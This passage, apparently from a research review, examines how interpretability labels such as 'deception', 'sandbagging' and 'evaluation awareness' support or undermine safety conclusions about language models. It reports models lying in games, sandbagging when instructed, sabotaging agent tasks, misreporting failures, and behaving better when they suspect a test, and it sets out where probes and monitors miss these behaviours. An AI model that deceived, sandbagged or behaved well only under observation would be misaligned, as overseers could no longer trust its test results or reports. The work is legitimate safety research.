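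A possible objection is that authors would copy standard wording without thinking. Lin and Liu accept the risk and want reviewers to distinguish substantive assumptions and tests from empty checklists. Stating an assumption lets other researchers see what they could test to refute the label, though it does not make the assumption true.

### When prediction and control are enough

A more pragmatic reply is that a label need not be uniquely correct, as long as it helps people predict and control the model. Méloux, Portet and colleagues discuss this position and read part of Wu and colleagues' reply this way. If patching a direction reliably changes the answer, the direction is useful whichever pathway is responsible. This standard is reasonable for someone who only wants to steer a model on familiar prompts.

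The cost becomes clearer when the conditions change. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small models on Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero. Each neuron then has few connections, so researchers can read a small circuit in full. In one task, a model had to decide whether to close a list with one bracket or two. Its circuit worked in three steps:

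1. The embedding of an opening bracket activates a "bracket detector".
2. An attention head averages the detector's output over the text so far and stores the result in the residual stream.
3. A later head checks whether this average is high enough to indicate a nested list, and if so makes two closing brackets more likely.

"Nesting depth" is a useful label for the stored average on the original task, but the average also depends on the length of the text. If the detector outputs 1 for an opening bracket and 0 for any other token, two opening brackets give an average of 0.2 over ten tokens but 0.05 over 40. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would fail to close long nested lists correctly, and it did. Long lists caused the same error in ordinary dense models of similar ability.

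A pragmatist could count the wrong prediction about long lists against the label "nesting depth" without knowing the mechanism, but only once somebody had tested long lists. Knowing the mechanism gave the researchers a reason to run that test, which a score from short lists would not have done.

Control can be similarly limited. Someone could use the two dimensions from the addition experiment to change Llama's answers, but removing them to stop the model from carrying would still leave it able to add. Rival labels can coexist harmlessly only if they lead to the same predictions for every input and intervention that matters for the intended use. "Nesting depth" and "average number of opening brackets per token" match well enough on short lists but can differ on long ones.

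## Safety conclusions that rested on a wrong or overstated label

Researchers and developers already use labels such as "deception" and "evaluation awareness" to judge whether a model is safe. If the label is wrong, the judgement may be wrong too. Later tests have refuted some of these conclusions, as happened with the apparent control on hallucination in Vicentino's study. Other conclusions are in doubt because another explanation fits the same evidence and nobody has yet run a test to distinguish between them.

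### Deception latents that stayed inactive during lies

In *The Secret Agenda*, Caleb DeLeeuw and colleagues tested whether a safety team could use a deception latent as an alarm, or make a model honest by turning the latent down. They used a game based on Secret Hitler, in which some players win by hiding which team they are on.

Each model read an invented transcript of earlier rounds, in which it was the secret leader of the Fascist team. The other players then asked which team it belonged to. A law in the game forbade lying, but the next president could pardon anyone who broke it, and a model that told the truth would probably lose the game. All 38 models lied at least once. The six models that also played a version with teams called Snails and Slugs each lied at least once there too.

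The team examined Gemma 2 with Gemma Scope, a public set of sparse autoencoders. Latents labelled "deception and manipulation", "falsehoods in political speech" and "misinformation in news contexts" were inactive during most of the lies. Only one latent, with a label about secrecy in interactions, was reliably active. In Llama 3.3 70B, the team used a tool from the company Goodfire to turn more than 100 deception-related latents up or down, but the model still claimed to be a Snail when it was the leader of the Slugs. Turning down a latent about bananas did stop the model from mentioning bananas, so the tool could at least control a topic.

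A few clear lies told while the "deception" latents were inactive are enough to show that, for these latents, inactivity does not mean the model is honest. The results are much weaker evidence of how often such latents fail, because each model played only 2 to 30 times, and DeLeeuw and colleagues call their findings preliminary. Searching for latents by label could also have missed the ones that matter for lying. Bluffing in a game that rewards it may differ from deceiving a user, although the Gemma latents were also inactive on selected examples of a model hiding insider trading.

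The labels may still be correct if the latents track talk about deception, because a player who says "I am a Snail" doesn't mention deception. That would also explain the steering results, since making a model less likely to discuss deception wouldn't necessarily change which team it claims to be on. A direct test would compare the latents' activity on truthful text about liars with their activity on lies that never mention lying.

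DeLeeuw and colleagues had more success when they ignored the labels. They gave Llama models 149 prompts about insider trading, and plots of latent activations separated cases where the model made the trade from cases where it refused. They suggest that the latents capture ethical decision-making, but the latents that differed most had labels such as "Trade execution code patterns" and "Quantity fields in structured data". The plots may therefore have separated the text by how much detail about trading it contained.

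### A sandbagging label that did no better than an unrelated one

Sandbagging means deliberately performing below one's ability, for instance to hide dangerous knowledge from a safety test. Goodfire's list of latents for Llama 3.3 70B includes one labelled "Intentional misrepresentation of true capability or value for strategic advantage". *Can SAE steering reveal sandbagging?* describes an attempt to recover hidden knowledge by steering with this latent and 14 others. Of those 14, four had labels related to deception or testing, five had labels about expertise, accuracy or following instructions, and five had unrelated labels.

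The team told Llama that it would be shut down if it seemed too competent, and that it should get as many answers wrong as possible. On 1,000 questions from WMDP, the multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, accuracy fell from 58.6% to 15.6%. The team then steered with each latent at four strengths and calculated

recovery = (steered accuracy − sandbagging accuracy) / (normal accuracy − sandbagging accuracy)

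The table shows some of the best results. The last column converts recovery back into accuracy.

| Intervention | Recovery | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Turning down "Random selection probability word problems" | 26.3% | 26.9% |
| Turning down "Intentional misrepresentation of true capability…" | 24.7% | 26.2% |
| Turning up a latent for Japanese emoticons | 21.8% | 25.0% |
| Telling the model that it is not being tested | 83.3% | 51.4% |

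The latent with a sandbagging label did slightly worse than one about word problems. The team called the results mixed but judged the relevant latents slightly better overall than the unrelated ones.

The accuracies suggest that steering may not have recovered any knowledge. With four options per question, guessing gives 25%, which corresponds to a recovery of 21.9%. The model's score of 15.6% was below chance, so it must have identified many of the right answers and chosen others. Steering may only have disrupted this avoidance, so that the model answered almost at random. The team also tried 60 combinations of latent and strength, so the best results are probably partly due to luck.

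This experiment shows that the labeled latent cannot be used to expose sandbagging, at least when the model has been instructed to sandbag. A safety team that trusted the label could have turned the latent down, seen a score of 26% and concluded that the model had little hazardous knowledge, when it could actually answer more than half of the questions.

### Directions for instructed and spontaneous lies

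Researchers often calculate a "deception direction" from examples of the model lying on instruction, which are easy to produce. Developers are more worried about lies that nobody asked for. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared the two kinds of deception in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. In the instructed setting, the prompt told the model to be honest, to invent something or to leave something out. In the spontaneous setting, the scenario only gave the model a reason to deceive, and another language model judged whether it had done so.

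At layer 35, the directions calculated from replies in the two settings had a cosine similarity of 0.52 for invented statements and 0.44 for omissions, far above the 0.01 expected by chance. The directions therefore share a component but also differ. Luikham also trained probes to separate honest from deceptive replies and tested them in both settings. Each probe's score is the average of its accuracy on honest replies and its accuracy on deceptive replies, so guessing would score 50%.

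| Training examples | Test examples | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed | Instructed | 100% |
| Spontaneous | Instructed | 98.0% |
| Spontaneous | Spontaneous | 93.4% |
| Instructed | Spontaneous | 89.3% |

The last figure looks fairly good, but it is the best result for a probe trained on instructed lies. When probes also had to identify the type of deception, those trained on instructed lies recognised only 16% of spontaneous inventions and 39% of spontaneous omissions. They correctly labelled more than 99% of honest replies, so they would have looked excellent on a test with few lies.

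Steering showed the opposite pattern, and directions from instructed lies generally worked better than those from spontaneous ones. On prompts that gave the model a reason to invent something, adding the instructed direction raised the average invention rating from 6 to 85 out of 100, while adding the spontaneous direction raised it to 46. Subtracting the instructed direction turned 97% of spontaneous inventions into honest replies, and subtracting the spontaneous one turned 86%. Six random directions did so in 35% of cases on average, so a substantial part of the apparent effect doesn't depend on which direction is subtracted.

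The best directions for steering came from the last token of the prompt, but a probe trained and tested on spontaneous deception at that token scored only 53%, barely better than guessing. A direction taken from one position can therefore control deception well even when a probe at that position can't reliably detect it, much as harm and refusal can have separate directions. The label "deception direction" doesn't distinguish between controlling deception and detecting it. Luikham studied only one model and a small number of spontaneous inventions, so the pattern may not hold elsewhere.

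### Probes that do detect falsehoods

Probes may still be able to detect lies despite these problems. In an earlier study, Cooney and colleagues trained models to pursue hidden goals and deny having them, and found probes ineffective at detecting the denials. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) got good results on most of the same models with a larger and more varied training set. The set contains 163,016 transcripts from 28 groups of sources, including ordinary conversations, deception games and cases in which an assistant misreports what a tool returned.

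The team's probes are meant to detect "knowing falsehoods", a term the team uses instead of the broad label "deception". A knowing falsehood is a statement that the model believes is false. This definition excludes true but misleading statements and requires no evidence of intent to deceive. In the training data, the evidence that a statement is false appears earlier in the transcript.

To test whether the probes could detect sabotage, the team gave AI agents an ordinary task and also secretly told some of them to carry out a harmful side task. After each action, the team added the question "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probes' scores for the replies "Yes" and "No". This method detects sabotage by checking whether the agent's denial would be false.

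The main measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful action gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 50%. The best probes reached 98.7% and 98.0% on two sets of tasks, compared with 97.7% and 97.6% for the best language models that monitored the agents' actions as text. At thresholds that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless steps, the best probe on one large Qwen model caught more of the later steps in sabotage runs than a separate monitor model, by 25 to 28 percentage points.

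These agents sabotaged their tasks because they had been told to, so the experiment doesn't show that probes detect sabotage an agent starts by itself. Other tests are closer to spontaneous lying. Chinese models sometimes gave false answers to politically sensitive questions in ordinary use, and all four types of probe separated these from truthful answers with an AUROC of at least 98% in every model except the smallest.

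The models with hidden goals provide a stricter test, because the same denial can be a lie from one model and the truth from another. The probe's AUROC was between 90.4% and 99.7% for five of the eight models, 81% and 83% for two others, and only 63% for the last, which was trained to sandbag on mathematics. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that this model may not have believed it had the goal, since the AUROC rose to 93% when the prompt included an example of its sandbagging. This explanation is plausible, but it implies that a probe for knowing falsehoods can miss a harmful tendency that the model does not represent as its own.

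A simpler method, comparing how likely the model was to admit or deny that its answer was false, did about as well on these models. Its median AUROC was 91.3%, compared with 90.8% for one of the best probes. The results overturn the general conclusion that probes cannot detect lies about hidden goals, but they do not show that probes are always the best way to detect such lies.

Some probes can also predict deception before it happens. In *Before Agent Tells The Lie*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave a 14-billion-parameter Qwen agent tasks that it could not complete properly, for instance because of a broken tool or missing file. The agent could report the problem or pretend that it had succeeded. Activations from before the agent's first clearly honest or deceptive action predicted the outcome with an AUROC of 89.4%. The AUROC was close to chance (51.2%) from the first step alone, but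 reached 80.0% after ten steps.

Steering towards honesty changed 56% of a selected set of deceptive runs into honest ones. Measuring how much of this effect is specific to the honesty direction requires a comparison with random directions, which changed 35% of replies in Luikham's experiment. The prediction results support a label such as "signal of later misreporting" better than "intention to deceive", because signs that a task is going badly could also predict that an agent will misreport it, even before the agent has decided to.

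### A latent for fraud or pretence

Some developers' conclusions about deception are still in doubt. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), which reports tests done before the model's release, describes a latent labelled "fraud/deception". The latent was active on text about scams, often involving false identities, and it promoted the words "fake", "false" and "disguise".

The latent was also often active when users asked Claude to play a human character, including in a harmless exercise for training call-centre staff. Anthropic suggests that training models to play human roles could strengthen their representations of fraud, and it cannot rule out that the model represented the exercise as deceptive. But the label "pretending to be someone else" fits the same evidence, including the promoted words. Under that label, activity during role-play is expected and no reason for concern.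 The published examples show what activates the latent and which words it promotes, but not whether it contributes to dishonest behaviour.

Anthropic had better evidence in a related case. During a test, an early version of the model received fake search results claiming that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team, and it answered the user without mentioning the claim. Active latents included one labelled "ignoring prompt injections" and another labelled "holding back one's true thoughts". A prompt injection is text planted in a model's input to make it follow someone else's instructions. Anthropic concluded that the model recognised the results as fake but also represented its silence as concealment.

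To check this, the researchers had the model write analyses of the conversation as an outside observer. Twelve of the 30 analyses mentioned that the reply could seem uncooperative or deceptive. This is evidence that the model can recognise the omission as concealment, and it doesn't depend on the latent's label. It doesn't show that the model represented the omission that way while writing the original reply.

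### Claims of experience when deception latents are turned down

Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025), in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, used deception latents to study whether a model's claims to be conscious are sincere. They first told seven models to focus on their own focus and keep feeding their output back into their input. When then asked about any direct experience, six of the models described one in at least 96% of trials, and the seventh did so in 66%. Most models almost never described one after prompts about Roman history or the concept of consciousness.

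These claims could have been role-play. To test this, the researchers asked Llama 3.3 70B whether it was conscious while steering it with latents labeled as related to deception or role-play. In each trial, they turned two to four of these latents down or up together. The model answered yes in 96% of 50 trials with the latents turned down and in 16% of 50 trials with them turned up.

The argument from this result to sincerity has three steps:

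1. The latents promote deception or role-play by the model.
2. Turning them down therefore makes its answers more honest.
3. The model claims to be conscious more often when they are down, so its denials are more likely to be role-play than its claims.

Berg and colleagues offer the third step as what the results imply if taken at face value, and do not conclude that the model is conscious. But even this weaker conclusion depends on the labels. If we replace the labels with numbers, as McDermott recommended for "UNDERSTAND", the experiment shows only that subtracting certain vectors makes Llama answer this question yes and adding them makes it answer no.

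*The Secret Agenda* gives a reason to doubt the first two steps. Both studies steered Llama 3.3 70B with Goodfire's latents, including one labelled "tactical deception and misdirection methods". In *The Secret Agenda*'s game, the model still lied about its team when this latent was turned all the way down, so turning it down is weak evidence that an answer about consciousness is honest. This is not a direct refutation, because the studies used different prompts and combinations of latents.

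Berg and colleagues also tested the labels on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to draw out common misconceptions. Truthfulness averaged 0.44 with the latents turned down and 0.20 with them turned up, and it was higher with them turned down in 28 of 29 categories. This is good evidence that the latents affect more than talk about consciousness. But repeating a popular misconception is not the same as lying. The comparison also doesn't establish that turning the latents down improved truthfulness, since turning them up could have caused the whole difference by making the answers worse. Comparing both results with the unsteered model and with random latents steered at the same strength would help show whether it did.

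Alternatively, the latents may affect the model's trained tendency to deny being conscious. Berg and colleagues tested a broader version of this idea by steering the latents while the model responded to requests for violent, sexual and other discouraged content. They found little systematic change, so the latents do not seem to control obedience to safety training in general. They accept that the latents could still have a narrower effect on denials of consciousness. They also note that a model could imitate human descriptions of experience without representing this as role-play, in which case deception latents would not reveal the imitation.

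After control prompts about history or consciousness, turning down the role-play latents produced no claims of experience. If the model's usual denials were role-play, this should arguably have removed some of those denials. The model may have something to report only after focusing on itself, but then its denials after the control prompts could be sincere. No independent replication seems to have been published, so the label "honesty" for this steering effect remains in doubt.

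### Labels for awareness of being tested

Developers have used labels for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it's being tested, in decisions about real products. If a model behaves well only because it recognises a test, its good results are weak evidence of how it will behave in use. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) reports an attempt to measure this effect by suppressing the recognition.

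The tests included 100 invented situations designed to elicit unethical behavior from the model, such as deleting evidence of its own misconduct. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never behaved unethically, but in over 80% of cases its output mentioned that it might be in a test. Anthropic selected ten latents that might represent awareness of being tested. Four had become more active on such tests during training and were labeled "Fake or suspicious content", "Fictional content and entities", "Machine-generated text" and "Rationalism and AI safety". Anthropic also calculated four directions from pairs of sentences, such as one describing a real scenario and one a fictional scenario.

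Steering against any of these vectors made the model mention testing less often. With some vectors, the model also started to take unethical actions, in at most 8 to 9% of cases. As a control, Anthropic steered against ten random latents with the same length as the selected ones, which reduced mentions of testing less and produced no unethical actions. Anthropic concluded that the model's good behaviour depended partly on evaluation awareness. Even with steering, the model behaved no worse than the earlier Claude Sonnet 4, which took unethical actions in about 11% of cases.

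The control makes it unlikely that an arbitrary disturbance of this size would have had the same effect. It is less informative for the four directions calculated from sentence pairs, because Anthropic did not scale them to the same length as the latents. Anthropic also chose the steering strengths by hand to make the effects as large as possible without making the text incoherent.

Comparison with random latents also cannot rule out a related but different label. None of the four latents above has a label that mentions being tested. The latent labelled "fake or suspicious content" could make the model more cautious about anything that seems wrong, in a test or not. Suppressing it might then make the model behave worse in ordinary use too. In one example, the steered model trained another model on private data marked "do not use", while stating that this broke the rules. Across a set of simulated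 conversations, most of the additional bad behaviour was compliance with harmful instructions, which we would also expect from a less cautious model.

Anthropic considered a similar explanation, that its vectors combine awareness with ethical behaviour, but thought it less likely because neither the sentence pairs nor the latents' top examples mention good or bad conduct. But wariness doesn't have to involve ethics. Researchers could separate wariness from evaluation awareness by steering the model on realistic tasks that it does not take for tests. If the steered model misbehaves just as often on those tasks, awareness of testing is probably not the cause.

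Another test provides some indirect evidence for Anthropic's explanation. In scenarios about financial crimes, the model mentioned testing only 10% of the time, so there was less awareness to remove, and steering never led it to misbehave. But the scenarios may not have tempted the model enough, since suppressing general wariness had no effect either.

Anthropic ran an earlier version of the model ten times on each of the 100 prompts. In the runs where the model did not mention testing, the four latents' natural activity distinguished good from bad behaviour only slightly better than chance. The latents may therefore contribute to the model's behaviour, but they explain little of why it behaves well in one run and badly in another.

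For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic removed some training material that it suspected of increasing evaluation awareness, then repeated the experiment with partly different vectors and tests. Steering still reduced mentions of testing, but bad behaviour increased only modestly. This time, random latents had similar but weaker effects in the simulated conversations. In tests of deception and of excessive agreement with users, random latents sometimes had effects as large as those of the selected vectors. Anthropic inferred that evaluation awareness matters less in Opus 4.5 than in Sonnet 4.5. The same result could also occur if the new vectors represented awareness less well.

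Anthropic used the same method to look for sandbagging on questions about practical biology. Suppressing awareness and refusal vectors did not significantly change the model's score. This is reassuring only if suppressing them would have exposed sandbagging, and the Llama experiment shows that a relevant label doesn't guarantee that. A useful positive control would be to test whether suppressing these vectors restores the score of a model known to be hiding its knowledge.

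In *Tim Hua's Shortform*, the AI researcher Tim Hua commented on the two system cards and argued that Anthropic should try to reduce mentions of testing further, perhaps to zero. He suggested that this would give more confidence that the model's unspoken awareness of being tested had also gone. A commenter objected that the steering could be affecting a mixture of traits, including the model's willingness to say controversial things, so the model might stop mentioning tests but still recognise them. Hua answered that the spoken and unspoken forms probably change together, especially when the vectors come from contrasting prompts rather than from examples of the model talking about tests. Neither had a direct measure of unspoken awareness to settle the question.

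These labels are still used. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview includes similar steering experiments. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of the card, suppressing evaluation awareness made the model more willing to help with misuse but had little effect on deception or power-seeking. *Section 4b*, from the same set of summaries, describes an automated system that monitored the model's training using latents labelled as deception, reward hacking and evaluation awareness. Anthropic's later card for Claude Mythos 5 cites interpretability results as evidence that the model is aware that some of its reckless actions are "transgressive".

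The summary of the Mythos Preview card also reports that internal measurements detected evaluation awareness in about 29% of simulated conversations. On this basis, it presents the model's behaviour in the other 71% as a more reliable guide to ordinary use. This inference resembles treating a model as honest when its deception latents are inactive, and it holds only if the measurement rarely misses awareness. Researchers could check this using conversations in which they know the model has recognised a test.
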